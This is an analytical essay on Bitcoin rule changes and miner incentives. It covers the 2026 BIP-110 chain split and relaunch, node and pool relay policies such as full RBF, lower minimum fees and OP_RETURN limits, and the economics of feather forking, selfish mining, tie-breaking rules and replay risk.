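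Miners never came close to a cascade. In the last period before compulsory signalling, 51 of 2,016 blocks signalled, or 2.5%, according to The Defiant's *BIP-110 Bitcoin Fork Stalls at Two Blocks as Its Only Miner Quits*. All 51 came from Ocean, a small pool whose chief technology officer, Luke Dashjr, had written the original draft of BIP-110. Ocean had made the signalling version of its blocks the default, but 18 of its 69 blocks in that period didn't signal. In July, orangesurf had predicted that enforcing nodes would end up stranded on a branch with little hash power.

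### The split of 8 August 2026

The pseudonymous developer 0xB10C monitored more than 50 nodes as the deadline passed, and published the times in *BIP-110 monitoring stream* (2026).

| Time (UTC) | Main chain | BIP-110 branch |
|---|---|---|
| **19:33** | 961,631, the last shared block | 961,631, the last shared block |
| **19:36** | 961,632, without the signal | |
| **20:12** | | 961,632, with the signal |
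| **20:19** | 961,633, from F2Pool | |
| **20:30** | 961,634, from an Ocean miner who didn't signal | |
| **21:49** | Already at 961,638 | 961,633 |

The two branches were the same length for seven minutes. If the BIP-110 miners had found the next block, even nodes that did not enforce the proposal would have switched to their branch, at least until other miners overtook it. The BIP-110 miners had 2.5% of hash power, so their chance of finding that block was about one in 40.

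By 22:00 UTC the minority branch was seven blocks behind, according to The Block's *Bitcoin’s BIP-110 supporters split onto minority chain as main network pulls ahead* (2026). Compulsory signalling began at the same block as a new difficulty period, so the branch faced the longest possible wait for its difficulty to adjust.

A group of miners called Roughnecks, working through Ocean, had found both blocks. They stopped at 03:40 UTC on 9 August, about six hours after finding the second. A day later they announced that they would resume, but 0xB10C had still seen no third block by 11 August, when the branch was more than 400 blocks behind.

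Lopp says that Roughnecks returned and eventually found two more blocks, making four. In a later proposal, *BLAKE2b Proof of Work (Consensus layer)*, Dashjr gives a final count of eight under the original mining puzzle. These counts are compatible because they describe the branch at different dates. It had two blocks on 11 August, four in Lopp's later account, and eight when it changed its puzzle at the end of August or later.

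Estimates of the branch's hash power also differ. Michael Saylor, who opposed the proposal, put the main chain's share at 99.85%, which leaves 0.15% for the branch. With that share, the branch would have had about a one in 5,000 chance of finding two blocks in the 136 minutes after the last shared block. With the 2.5% that had signalled beforehand, the chance would have been about 5%. The branch therefore probably had more hash power in the first hours than it did later.

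Some of that hash power came from miners who didn't know they were on the branch, because Ocean's default settings had sent their machines there for about 18 hours. The Defiant reports that Ocean reversed the default on 9 August and promised to pay these miners about 0.3 bitcoins in total (roughly $19,000 at the time), based on what they would have earned on the main chain. A minority branch normally has to attract miners who are willing to lose money, but these miners had joined by accident.

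The split stranded a much larger share of nodes than of mining power. On 10 August, 3,125 of 27,046 publicly reachable nodes (11.6%) were stuck on the branch's last block, and their owners could not see new payments being confirmed on the main chain. The campaign's own website began publishing instructions for leaving. Node counts are easy to inflate, so 11.6% may overstate the number of people involved, but even thousands of genuine users would not have made up for the missing exchanges and miners. The split had no noticeable effect on Bitcoin's price.

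People who wanted to spend coins on only one branch also faced replay. Most payments were valid on both branches, so anyone could copy a payment from one to the other, and someone who sold a coin on one branch could unintentionally lose its counterpart on the other. *What data to collect and monitor during the BIP-110 & BIP-300 forks* (2026), a discussion among network observers, includes evidence that most of the transactions in the branch's two blocks had already appeared on the main chain, while a handful appeared on the branch first.

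### The relaunch with a new puzzle

On 9 August, in *BIP 110*, Atack (2026) suggested marking the proposal as closed. Greg Tonoski objected that BIP-110 had activated, and said he was still running a node and accepting payments on the branch. Murch (2026) replied that the network had rejected the soft fork and that the branch was a separate coin. Under the proposal's schedule, only compulsory signalling had begun. The branch was at block 961,633, more than 4,000 blocks away from enforcing the data limits.

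Other supporters wanted to replace the miners, and by 20 August they were planning to revive the branch. Faridi (2026) warned in *BIP-110 Revival Push Brings Chain-Split And Replay Risks Back Into Focus* that the lack of replay protection was still a danger.

Dashjr later published a specification for the relaunch. From block 961,640, the branch replaced Bitcoin's mining puzzle with one based on a different hash function, BLAKE2b, which existing Bitcoin mining chips can't compute. The changeover block had to include a newspaper headline dated 30 August. Its target was about four million times easier to meet than before, so a small group of new miners could find blocks.

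Dashjr estimated that under the old puzzle, with 0.15% of the previous hash power, the first difficulty adjustment would have taken about 25 years. The new puzzle removed that obstacle and prevented Bitcoin's miners from overwhelming the branch with their existing machines. But changing the puzzle was a hard fork, so even the nodes that had enforced BIP-110 had to install new software to follow the branch. Supporters, who had hoped to change the rules for everyone, were now starting a new mining network.

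### Did the miners break the rules?

Dashjr maintains that it was the miners who left Bitcoin. In his account, BIP-110's signalling rule took effect on 8 August, nearly all miners deliberately broke it, and they attempted a hostile hard fork by building on one another's invalid blocks. He calls the main chain "Spamcoin". Ohm similarly accused large pools of colluding to carry out a secret hard fork.

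BIP-110 nodes did treat the miners' blocks as invalid, so the account is consistent if BIP-110 was already part of Bitcoin's rules. But in a hard fork, old nodes reject the new blocks, whereas nodes without BIP-110 kept accepting the main chain. The BIP-110 software began rejecting blocks that lacked the signal, while the majority, as The Defiant points out, changed no rules.

Ohm's proposal also described the data limits as new consensus rules and left the community to decide whether they were worth the risks. There is no sign that most exchanges, custodians and users adopted them, and a deadline in the proposal's own software doesn't make them shared rules. If most had adopted them, Dashjr would have had a stronger case. Miners who refused would then have been making coins that most buyers rejected, and people might well have come to regard the enforcing branch as Bitcoin.

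Another weakness in the accusation of collusion is that miners didn't have to agree on anything to defeat BIP-110; each could keep making the same kind of blocks as before. No pool other than Ocean had signalled in the final period. Pools may have discussed BIP-110 privately, but they didn't need to for it to fail.

### Why 2026 did not repeat 2017

Supporters of BIP-110 hoped a firm deadline would break the deadlock, as one seemed to have done for SegWit, but the two campaigns began from very different positions.

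| | SegWit in 2017 | BIP-110 in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| **Business support** | More than 50 companies signed an agreement that included it | Very few companies, the largest being a small pool |
| **Hash power** | Pools with over 80% signed the agreement | 2.5% of blocks signalled |
| **Node software** | Most nodes could already enforce SegWit | Only nodes with the BIP-110 software could enforce it |
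| **Markets** | Futures let traders bet on competing coins | One prediction market traded 4.6 bitcoins in total |
| **What the change offered** | More room for payments and new uses | Less stored data, and probably lower fees for miners |

Lopp considers BIP-110's lack of economic support decisive. He notes that Bitcoin Cash had billionaire backers who controlled large companies, including Bitmain, and still failed to win over most of the network. BIP-110 had few wealthy supporters. Foytik and colleagues also attribute SegWit's activation partly to commitments from major businesses. In their model, a change with as little business support as BIP-110 had fails whatever the mining pools do.

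Markets offered miners almost no evidence that buyers would pay for a BIP-110 coin. In 2017, futures had given businesses an early estimate of what each coin might be worth, which helped them judge whether preparing for it was worthwhile. Lopp offered to bet on the value of a BIP-110 coin, but nobody accepted, and some supporters said they considered gambling immoral. Prices on the one prediction market mostly implied less than a 20% chance of success, though that figure may have been badly wrong because so little money was at stake.

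BIP-110 also left little room for compromise. In 2017, opponents of SegWit wanted larger blocks, and a promise of them led miners with most of the hash power to join a single agreement. Miners who opposed BIP-110 wanted to keep the existing rules, which they could do without anyone's consent.

SegWit had the support of businesses and, eventually, miners. SegWit2x began with the support of most miners but failed to win over enough users, and BIP-110 had the support of neither most miners nor enough users. A user-activated soft fork should have the most power when most of the economy clearly enforces a rule against most miners, but that did not happen in any of these disputes.

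## Policies each miner sets alone: fees, filters and size limits

Supporters of BIP-110 wanted a consensus rule against stored data because nodes' policies had failed to keep it out of blocks. Miners follow a consensus rule mainly because breaking it could leave them on a branch that nobody else accepts. A miner who ignores a restrictive policy doesn't split the chain, and so keeps the block reward and any extra fees.

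### Why a few miners can defeat a filter

If miners with a share *s* of the hash power accept a kind of transaction that all the others filter out, such a transaction waits an average of 1/*s* blocks. With 5% of hash power accepting it, the average wait is 20 blocks, or a little over three hours, and the chance that it is still waiting after a day is less than one in a thousand. At 1%, the average wait is about 17 hours.

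A miner who filters out transactions loses their fees, while any benefit is shared by everyone. Suppose ten miners have equal hash power, and a batch of stored images pays $100 in fees. Each batch also lowers the value of the miners' coins by $300 in total, perhaps because buyers dislike the clutter. The miner who includes a batch gains $100 and bears $30 of the harm. If all ten miners include a batch in every block they mine, each loses $200 on average over ten blocks, though none would gain by stopping alone.

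This is a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by defecting whatever the others do. Universal filtering isn't an equilibrium here, unlike universal refusal in the six-miner game. A miner with more than a third of the hash power would bear more than $100 of the harm, but that doesn't give it a reason to filter, because its filter would only delay the images until another miner found a block.

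A filter can still last for years if the transactions it blocks pay too little for anyone to bother changing a setting.

### How a transaction reaches a willing miner

Senders also have to get their transactions to a miner who will take them. Each node keeps the unconfirmed transactions its policy allows in a list called its mempool, and passes them on to connected nodes.

Todd (2022), in *Announcement*, calculated how few permissive nodes the network needs. A node by default opens connections to eight others. If a share *f* of nodes is permissive, the chance that at least one of the eight will accept the transaction is

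1 − (1 − *f*)⁸.

This reaches 50% when only 8.3% of nodes are permissive, and 94% when 30% are.

The transaction then has to travel from one permissive node to the next. Each node opens eight connections, so it also receives about eight on average, for a total of about 16 neighbours. If fewer than about one node in 16 is permissive, a typical permissive node has less than one permissive neighbour, and most transactions get stuck near their senders. This rough calculation fits the estimate in Bitcoin Magazine's *Bitcoin Core or Bitcoin Knots* that filter supporters would need perhaps 95% of nodes to seriously hinder these transactions.

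A few well-connected nodes can get around even that. Todd points out that somebody could run one permissive node connected to every node that accepts incoming connections. Nodes running the Libre Relay software advertise themselves so they can find one another. Senders can also bypass the network by submitting transactions directly to a pool, for example through MARA's Slipstream service.

Todd (2025) reported that some filter supporters had responded by running decoy nodes, which falsely advertised themselves as Libre Relay nodes and silently discarded the transactions. A node connected to eight advertised Libre Relay nodes would have a 57% chance of reaching at least one genuine one, even if nine in ten were decoys. Chris Guida, who supports filtering, expected that enough decoys would make the filters harder to get around.

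### Replacing an unconfirmed payment

A customer can pay a shop and then, before any miner confirms the payment, send the same coins elsewhere with a higher fee. Bitcoin Core nodes used to keep the first transaction unless the sender had marked it as replaceable. Under full replace-by-fee, or full RBF, a node accepts the higher-paying replacement even if the first transaction wasn't marked. Miners who adopt this policy earn more, but it makes it easier to cheat shops that hand over goods before a payment confirms.

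Suppose the first payment's fee is high enough to get it into the next block. If miners with a share *s* of the hash power accept the replacement, the customer's attempt succeeds with probability *s*. The shop is therefore at risk long before a majority of miners adopt the policy.

Bitcoin Core version 24, released in late 2022, added full RBF as an option that was off by default. In July 2023, *policy: Enable full-rbf by default* (petertodd, 2023) proposed turning it on by default. Todd initially estimated that 37% of hash power was already using it. The developer Anthony Towns objected that some pools might have dropped the original transactions because their fees were too low, and then accepted the replacements as new.

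Todd (2023) ran a better test the following month, described in *Full-RBF testing*. He sent transactions that pools had no reason to drop, because their fees were high enough for the next block, and sent a replacement for each one 30 seconds later. He found that at least four pools, with at least 31% of hash power, were using full RBF. He later raised the estimate in his proposal to more than 90%. By August 2024 it was about 100%, according to his comment on *Remove mempoolfullrbf* (instagibbs, 2024), a proposal to delete the option to turn full RBF off.

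GAP600, a company that insures businesses against reversed payments, had opposed the change. It doubted Todd's figures because it was checking about 350,000 transactions a month and had seen no increase in double spending. Another developer replied that the customers of GAP600's clients might simply have been honest. If so, the old policy had been protecting shops less than it seemed to.

Bitcoin Core finally made full RBF the default in version 28, released on 1 October 2024, when nearly all miners had already adopted it.

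### Fees below one satoshi

Nodes measure a transaction's size in virtual bytes (vB). At Bitcoin Core's old minimum fee rate of 1 satoshi per vB, the fee for a typical payment was 140 satoshis, or about eight cents at bitcoin's price in late November 2026.

In June 2025, a developer known as mononaut got a transaction confirmed at a tenth of that rate. It cost 11 satoshis, and MARA mined it after about a month, according to ForkLog. If a pool with 5% of hash power had received the transaction at the start and been willing to include it, the expected wait would have been about three hours.

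Pools abandoned the old minimum a few weeks later. *Who Sets Bitcoin's Mempool Policy?* (Kumar, 2026) dates this and other changes at 22 pools. Kumar compared each pool's blocks with those that other pools found at around the same time, because a simple count of unusual transactions would also depend on how many were sent. The share of hash power accepting fees below 1 satoshi rose from 26% on 15 July to 85% on 27 July 2025. It had reached half by 22 July, 43 days before Bitcoin Core released a version with a lower default.

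Miners had to adjust only two settings to adopt the change. In the 90 days after half the hash power had adopted it, these cheap transactions earned adopters 82,889 satoshis per block, or 3.1% of their fee income. At the late-November 2026 price, that is about $49 a block, or $1,400 a day for a pool with 20% of the hash power.

Protos' *Bitcoin's minimum transaction fee just got cut by 90%* describes the old minimum as collusion that broke down when pools had empty block space. The incentives are consistent with that explanation, but the minimum would also have held if pools had just kept Bitcoin Core's default.

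The change was fast partly because few people make the decision. AntPool lowered its minimum on 18 July, and eight smaller pools whose blocks closely resemble AntPool's did the same within 11 days of that date. The nine pools found about 31% of all blocks in Kumar's data, so a few related decisions could change the minimum for that share of the network.

Developers followed on 31 July, when glozow (2025), in *policy: lower the default blockmintxfee*, proposed cutting the default minimum fee rate to 0.1 satoshis per vB. The minimum is meant to make it expensive to flood the network with transactions. Sending a 1,000 vB transaction to 100,000 nodes uses up to 0.4 gigabytes of bandwidth, worth about four cents, or 40 satoshis at $100,000 per bitcoin. The change lowers the minimum fee for such a transaction from 1,000 satoshis to 100.

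Dashjr objected that everything below the old minimum was spam. Another participant replied that he had used fees that low to combine small coins, which reduces the number that nodes have to track. glozow also rejected blindly accepting whatever miners would take. Miners pay only a small part of the network's bandwidth costs, as a reply in *Changing the minimum relay feerate* points out.

### The data limit in Bitcoin Core 30

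Bitcoin Core 30, released on 9 October 2025, removed the 83-byte limit on data in OP_RETURN outputs, the parts of a transaction that carry data and that nobody can spend. According to The Block, the new default allowed up to 100,000 bytes in such an output. The release also allowed several of these outputs in one transaction.

Before the release, only F2Pool and MARA regularly mined transactions with large outputs. Pools with 16% of hash power accepted them by release day, and that share rose to half by 8 May 2026 and 68% by early November, though AntPool had mined none.

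Large outputs brought adopters only about 1,631 satoshis a block, or roughly $1, so the slow adoption does not contradict the prisoner's dilemma. Kumar concludes that pools were taking a position on the dispute rather than deciding based on revenue.

Kumar predicted that pools would act before Bitcoin Core whenever a change needed only a setting. The data limit was a good test because a pool could already allow one large output by changing a setting, but allowing several outputs needed new code. The prediction failed, since support for each form was the same on release day, at 16% of hash power.

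Nodes adopted all three policies later than miners did.

| | Full RBF | Fees below 1 satoshi per vB | Large data outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Half of hash power accepts** | Before August 2024 | 22 July 2025 | 8 May 2026 |
| **Bitcoin Core changes its default** | 1 October 2024 | 3 September 2025 | 9 October 2025 |
| **Half of reachable nodes relay by default** | 1 July 2025 | 6 September 2026 | 4 November 2026 |
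| **Latest share of hash power** | About 100% | 100% | 68% |

The last date for nodes is uncertain because only half of Kumar's alternative counts show a majority by mid-November. When half the hash power had begun accepting large outputs, 69% of nodes still filtered them by default. These included the 14.2% that ran Bitcoin Knots, a version of the software that Dashjr maintains.

Looser policies that pay miners little can also take a long time to spread. Kumar studied four such policies, which protect users of Lightning, a payment network built on Bitcoin, when they need to withdraw their money. The policies required new code and brought pools at most 0.016% of their fee income. They took between 8 and 20 months to reach half the hash power, and seven of the pools that resemble AntPool never adopted them. But once 89% of hash power had adopted them, the holdouts hardly mattered, since the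 average wait was only 1.1 blocks.

### Whether filters still deter

Filter supporters reply that a filter doesn't have to stop every transaction to be useful. Delay, extra cost and the need for special software may persuade people to store their data elsewhere. According to Bitcoin Magazine, earlier limits on OP_RETURN appeared to push some projects to other cryptocurrencies, and people often explain Ethereum's origin this way. Bitcoin Core's developers agree that filters have discouraged wasteful uses. But they argue that filters work only while users and miners are content with the alternatives, because otherwise users can deal with miners directly.

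Kumar's figures give the deterrence argument some support. From November 2025 to January 2026, people made a median of only 68 transactions a month that broke the old OP_RETURN limits. A sixth of hash power would already have accepted them, so the average wait would have been about an hour. After half the hash power had adopted the new limits, the median rose to 8,466 a month, with 26,122 in October 2026. The difficulty of getting these transactions mined may have held people back until then, but new demand could also have prompted some pools to change their policies.

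A filter on one kind of output may also just move the data elsewhere. Images are cheaper to store in another part of a transaction, using a method called inscriptions. Todd argued in *Remove arbitrary limits on OP_Return (datacarrier) outputs* (2025) that the limit had led some projects to disguise data as ordinary outputs that nobody can spend. Nodes can't tell these outputs from real coins, so they must track them indefinitely, whereas they can ignore an OP_RETURN output.

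Delaying transactions is also a poor way to target unwanted uses. Someone storing an image can usually wait a few hours, but a Lightning user may lose money if a withdrawal misses its deadline. If 30% of nodes relay a new type of payment, about one sender in 17 will at first have no neighbour that relays it, which is a serious failure rate for a payment system.

### Blocks full of unfamiliar transactions

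A miner who breaks with common policy also takes a small risk that its blocks will spread slowly. Nodes normally send each other a short list of a new block's transactions, and the receiving node rebuilds the block from its mempool. If the receiving node's policy kept some of those transactions out, it has to request them first.

In a July 2024 comment on *policy: enable full-rbf by default* (1440000bytes, 2024), Gregory Maxwell reported that a node with the old default could rebuild 64.58% of blocks without requesting any transactions, compared with 94.44% for a node using full RBF. The switch to lower fees in 2025 had a similar effect. According to *Stats on compact block reconstructions*, monitoring nodes had to request transactions for 40–50% of blocks in early June, usually less than 10 kilobytes each time. Two months later, they had to for 70% of blocks, and requests averaged close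 to 800 kilobytes. The figures improved once the nodes lowered their own minimum fee.

Dashjr said this design was originally meant to pressure miners to match nodes' policies. In theory, that pressure could be strong. Each second of delay to a block gives other miners about a 1 in 600 chance of finding a competing block. If the first miner lost every such race, a delay of 0.16 seconds would, on average, cancel the 82,889 satoshis earned from cheap transactions.

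The real penalty was probably smaller, since pools adopted the lower minimum anyway. Pools can send blocks to one another directly, and some start on the next block as soon as they see a header. Any penalty also shrinks as more miners and nodes accept the same transactions. Each miner that breaks a filter therefore makes it slightly more attractive for others to do the same (a weak strategic complement), which may be another reason why pools lowered their minimum fees in quick succession.

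### Turning a policy into a rule by threat

A pool with a share *a* of the hash power can try to make other miners obey its filter by announcing that it won't build on any block containing a blacklisted transaction. If it refused forever, it would probably end up on its own branch, like the BIP-110 miners. In feather forking, the pool refuses only until someone else extends the offending block, then returns to the main branch.

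The forum post *Feather-fork*, which introduced the idea, calculates how often the pool would succeed. The pool has to find the next two blocks, because finding only one would produce a tie. If the pool has a share *a* of hash power, the probability of this is *a*², or 4% for a pool with 20%. A miner who includes the transaction therefore loses an average of 4% of a block's reward, or about $7,500 at late-November 2026 values.

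The fee has to make up for this loss. All the fees in an average block came to only about $1,600 that month, so almost no transaction would pay enough to be worth including. In principle, the pool could keep a transaction out of other miners' blocks without a majority and without carrying out the threat.

Miners strengthen the threat only if they refuse to build on blocks that include the transaction. Leaving it out of their own blocks isn't enough, because they would still build on another miner's block that includes it. Two pools with 20% and 10% of the hash rate would together succeed 9% of the time if both refused.

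Carrying out the threat is expensive. With probability *a*(1 − *a*), the pool finds the first block but not the second and loses the reward it would have earned by accepting the offending block.

| Hash power refusing to build | Expected loss to the miner who includes the transaction | Expected cost to those who refuse |
|---|---|---|
| **10%** | 1% of a block reward | 9% |
| **20%** | 4% | 16% |
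| **30%** | 9% | 21% |
| **40%** | 16% | 24% |

A pool with 20% of the mining power loses four times as much as the miner it punishes. As in the game of chicken, the threat costs the pool little only if other miners believe it. If even a few ignored it, keeping it up could become very expensive.

*Feather-fork* assumes that miners would change their behaviour to avoid small expected losses, and acknowledges that the attack fails if more than half the network runs ordinary software that builds on any valid block. Under its formula, a miner with 0.08% of hash power could deter a transaction that pays 200 satoshis, but no pool is likely to keep track of threats that small.

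The post also considers a stronger threat, in which the pool keeps refusing until two more blocks follow the offending one. This raises the chance of success to about 5.3% for a pool with 20% of hash power, and it also puts the miner of the next block at risk. The post therefore argues that if all miners are rational, none will include the transaction, whatever its fee.

That conclusion holds only if miners expect one another to abandon the offending block. If the other 80% of hash power keeps building on that block, a small miner who adds the next block there will keep its reward at least 96% of the time, compared with only about 23% for a block found on the pool's side. Ignoring the threat is therefore also an equilibrium, so the pool has to convince miners that others will give in.

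### When each miner chooses a block size limit

Bitcoin Unlimited, a version of the Bitcoin software introduced in late 2015, let miners and node owners set their own block size limits, much as they already set their own minimum fees. Pools including ViaBTC, GBMiners and BTC.TOP supported it, according to Bitcoin Magazine's *A Closer Look at Bitcoin Unlimited’s Configurable Block Size Proposal*. Until late June 2017, it had more support from miners than any other plan for increasing Bitcoin's capacity.

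Bitcoin Unlimited's supporters expected a common limit to emerge because miners would want to stay together. A node that had rejected a block as too large would later accept it if other miners built enough blocks on top, which was meant to prevent permanent splits. But a block size limit is a consensus rule, not a policy. Bitcoin Magazine's *How Bitcoin Unlimited Users May End Up on Different Blockchains* describes several ways the design could divide users, temporarily or permanently.

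Suppose miners with half the hash power set a block size limit of 1 MB and the rest set 2 MB, and miners with the lower limit accept a larger block once its branch is four blocks long. An attacker publishes one 2 MB block and then stops mining. The two halves now work on different branches. Everybody ends up on the 1 MB branch if it gets ahead before the 2 MB branch reaches four blocks, and on the 2 MB branch otherwise.

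The attacker's block loses this race about 45% of the time, and the network discards 1.5 blocks on average. The attacker therefore loses a little under half a block on average, while other miners together lose about one. If all nodes had shared a 1 MB limit, they would have rejected the large block immediately and only the attacker would have lost anything.

A real attacker would keep mining and could choose which branch to help. Zhang and Preneel analysed this in *On The Necessity Of A Prescribed Block Validity Consensus* (2017), computing the best strategies for three kinds of miner: one who follows the protocol and wants profit, one who breaks it for profit, and one who isn't interested in profit.

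CoinDesk's *Research Finds Design Flaws in Scaling Proposal Bitcoin Unlimited* reports that even miners who followed the proposal's protocol could earn more than their share of hash power would justify, and could cause long forks more easily and more often than under Bitcoin's existing rules. These attacks are possible because miners can set different size limits, so some accept a block that others reject as too large. Miners could prevent the attacks by all choosing the same limit, but Bitcoin Unlimited gave them no way to ensure that they did.

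## Who bears the cost: fairness when only some adopt

In the Bitcoin Unlimited example, an attacker gives up about half a block and makes the other miners lose a whole one. Partial adoption often spreads losses this unevenly. People who call the result unfair can mean different things, which don't always occur together: that miners don't earn in proportion to their work, that somebody lost money through a change they never agreed to, or that the people affected had no say.

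### Pay in proportion to work

A pool with 5% of the hash power should earn about 5% of the rewards. Some soft forks cut this to zero for miners who haven't upgraded. In *soft forks are safer than hard forks*, Todd gives the example of BIP 65, his change that lets people lock coins until a chosen time. As with BIP 66, upgraded nodes rejected every block from old software once 95% of blocks supported the change, so miners who hadn't upgraded lost nearly all their blocks.

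The miners who upgrade eventually collect what the others lose. Their daily income doesn't change at first, because the rejected blocks only slow the chain down. After the next retarget, difficulty is 5% lower and they earn 5.3% more. If the same kind of rule took effect at 55% adoption, almost half of all work would earn nothing and the upgraded miners would eventually earn 82% more.

This fails the test of proportional pay, but a miner can usually avoid the loss by installing new software. At the block reward of late November 2026, a pool with 5% of the hash power would lose about $1.35 million a day by not upgrading, so few pools would wait long. The unfairness is greater when a miner objects to the rule itself or runs modified software that takes months to update.

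Partial adoption could also hurt miners on the winning branch if it slowed the spread of blocks and made more of them go stale. A stale block is a valid block that loses a race to another block at the same height. BIP-110 nodes probably didn't slow the spread of blocks after the BIP-110 split, though an observer quoted in *Brainstorming* (2026) wondered whether they had. The observer counted six stale blocks in the two weeks or so after the split but had expected about two, and six or more would occur by chance only about one time in 60. However, ordinary nodes soon disconnect from nodes stuck on an old branch, and the BIP-110 node that the observer then checked had no ordinary nodes among its connections.

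### Rules for choosing between tied blocks

Pay isn't exactly proportional even when all miners use the same rules. Maeda, Sakurai and colleagues (2026), in *On the Incentive Compatibility of Block Propagation in Bitcoin*, measure the difference as

profit rate = (share of rewards − share of hash power) ÷ share of hash power.

Suppose every block takes *d* seconds to reach each other miner, and blocks are *T* seconds apart on average. A miner with a share *a* of the hash power then has a profit rate of

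(2*d*/*T*) × (*a* − *S*),

where *S* is the sum of all the miners' squared shares. Large miners come out ahead because they learn of their own blocks immediately, while everyone else wastes a few seconds working on the previous one.

The effect is small. If the seven pools in the signalling example, with shares from 30% down to 5%, face a delay of 3.5 seconds, the largest earns 0.13% more than its share and the smallest earns 0.16% less, a loss of about $2,100 a day. Direct measurements of Bitcoin's delay give 3.5 seconds, but the frequency of stale blocks implies only 0.09 seconds, which would reduce the smallest pool's loss to about $55 a day. Maeda and colleagues suggest that the two delay estimates differ because large miners have better connections than small ones.

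When two blocks tie, Bitcoin miners usually extend the one they received first. Two proposed alternatives are choosing at random and extending the most recently generated block. The next table uses the paper's formulas to show how much income the 5% pool loses if its connection becomes one second slower.

| Rule for ties | One second slower to send blocks | One second slower to receive them |
|---|---|---|
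| **First seen** | 0.14% | 0.14% |
| **Random** | 0.08% | 0.08% |
| **Last generated** | 0.14% | 0.02% |

The first-seen rule gives every miner with less than half the hash power a reason to send its own blocks and receive other miners' blocks quickly. This helps the network by reducing stale blocks. But a small miner with a poor connection loses the most under this rule, so pay depends on speed as well as hash power. None of the three rules rewards a miner for passing on blocks between two other miners. In the paper's model, a miner gains by not passing them on, because delays between its competitors waste their work.

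Maeda and colleagues assume that all miners use the same rule. A pool that switched to the random rule alone would gain or lose little. If two other miners' blocks tie and the pool finds the next block, its block breaks the tie and everyone follows it, whichever side the pool chose. If someone else finds the next block, the pool loses nothing by its choice. Partial adoption of a new tie-breaking rule is therefore harmless, but miners have little reason to adopt it. Large pools with fast connections benefit from the present rule and have no reason to switch first.

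### Inertial mining

A miner can also earn more than its share by selfish mining, which means keeping new blocks secret. If it gets two blocks ahead of the public chain, it waits until the others have nearly caught up, then publishes its branch and makes them abandon theirs. Mueller-Frank, Pan and Tamuz, in *Inertial Mining*, cite the standard result that this pays for any miner with a share above

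(1 − γ)/(3 − 2γ),

where γ is the fraction of other miners who take the selfish miner's side in a tie. If they divide evenly, the threshold is 25%. Bitcoin's ordinary mining protocol is therefore not an equilibrium when one miner is larger than that. Selfish mining seems to happen in practice too. Mueller-Frank and colleagues cite evidence consistent with it on several smaller currencies, most strongly on Monacoin and Bitcoin Cash.

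The paper's solution is for miners to leave the branch they are working on only when a rival branch is at least *I* blocks longer. If a selfish miner then reveals a branch that is one block longer, the others ignore it and the selfish miner gains nothing. The paper proves that if *I* is large enough and no miner has half the hash power, no miner can gain by departing from this protocol, but it doesn't calculate how large *I* has to be. The protocol needs no change to Bitcoin's consensus rules, and miners behave differently from today only when there are competing branches.

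But the proof assumes that every other miner has adopted the protocol. Suppose a pool with 5% of the hash power adopts it alone, with *I* set at six. Whenever a rival branch gets one block ahead, the other miners switch to it, but the pool keeps mining on the old branch until the gap reaches six. Each time, the pool wastes an average of 0.28 of a block, worth about $52,000. If the network has one tie a week and the pool starts on the losing side half the time, it loses about 0.3% of its income. It gets almost no protection in return, since one small pool can't stop a selfish miner's branch from winning.

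When half the hash power uses inertial mining, a one-block lead that would normally end the contest instead starts a race lasting ten blocks on average. Adopters lose 1.4 blocks on average in this race and the other miners lose 2.1, so by this point adopting is better. Inertial mining therefore has a tipping point, much like a consensus rule, even though no node rejects a block because of it. A group of large pools could get past the tipping point by switching together.

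Another approach is to pay miners for blocks that lose a race. *Optimal Reward Allocation via Proportional Splitting* (Aumayr, Avarikioti and colleagues, 2026) proposes FairChain, which divides the reward at each height among competing blocks in proportion to the work behind them. It also counts near misses, which are puzzle solutions not quite good enough for a block, to estimate that work more precisely. In the paper's calculations, a miner with 38% of the hash power can't earn more than 38% of the rewards, whereas under Bitcoin's rule it could earn more than half with the best strategy. One working blockchain has adopted the method. But a miner can't try FairChain alone, because it changes who receives the new coins and nodes must agree on that.

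### Whether soft forks coerce

Vitalik Buterin argued in 2017 that soft forks are more coercive than hard forks. People who dislike a hard fork can stay on the old branch by keeping their old software, but this doesn't work for a soft fork that most miners enforce, because nodes running the old software follow the majority's chain.

Supporters of soft forks also appeal to freedom of choice. Sztorc (2023), in *Soft Forks, Governance, Culture*, calls a soft fork an optional upgrade and a hard fork an immediate mandatory one. He is referring to the software people can choose to run, whereas Buterin is referring to the rules that apply to them. Someone who keeps old software through a soft fork can usually go on making payments as before, but can't avoid the effects of the new rule.

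Todd defends soft forks mainly because he considers them safer. If 5% of miners fail to upgrade for a soft fork, payments in their invalid blocks rarely get more than one or two confirmations before they disappear. After a hard fork, the same miners build their own branch, where a payment can get six or more confirmations. Someone who hasn't heard about the fork might hand over goods for coins that most people reject.

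Todd also answers the charge that soft forks are undemocratic. He says Bitcoin's users chose a system that allows soft forks, since Nakamoto could have made nodes reject blocks with unknown version numbers. This argument is weak, because accepting a way of changing the rules doesn't mean agreeing to every change. Todd's other reply is more persuasive. If 95% of the hash power opposes a group, the group's branch probably isn't secure anyway, so joining it should be a deliberate choice, and the branch probably needs a new mining puzzle. The BIP-110 supporters reached the same conclusion after their branch stalled.

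Opponents of a soft fork can still leave by writing a hard fork of their own. The two kinds of change differ mostly in who has to act. Supporters of a hard fork must persuade people to install new software, while opponents of a soft fork must organise an exit. This matters a lot because most people do nothing. But a hard fork gives dissenters a real choice only if enough of them stay on the old chain for exchanges to keep listing its coin.

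A rule change's effect on people matters at least as much as its type. Taproot added a way to lock coins without changing the old ones, so people who never used it had little reason to object. A majority of miners could use the same mechanism to freeze a particular person's coins. Hacking Distributed's *Ethereum is Inherently Secure Against Censorship* (2016) warned that Bitcoin's miners had this power and had so far chosen not to use it. It argued that even a majority of Ethereum's miners couldn't impose such a rule, because the checks would take a lot of computation and leave the miners open to attack. In Bitcoin, the owner of the frozen coins could keep running the old software and still see the coins there, but couldn't get a payment confirmed on the majority's chain.

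### Replay

A chain split can cost people money even if they support neither side. Suppose someone owned one bitcoin before a split and wants to sell the matching coin on a new branch, where it trades at 1% of bitcoin's price. The seller signs a payment sending that coin to a buyer. If both branches accept the same kinds of transaction, the buyer can copy the signed payment to the main chain and receive the seller's bitcoin as well. The cryptocurrency exchange LCX warned about this after the BIP-110 split.

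At late-November prices, the seller would earn $590 and risk $59,000. The sale is therefore worthwhile only if the chance of replay is below 1%.

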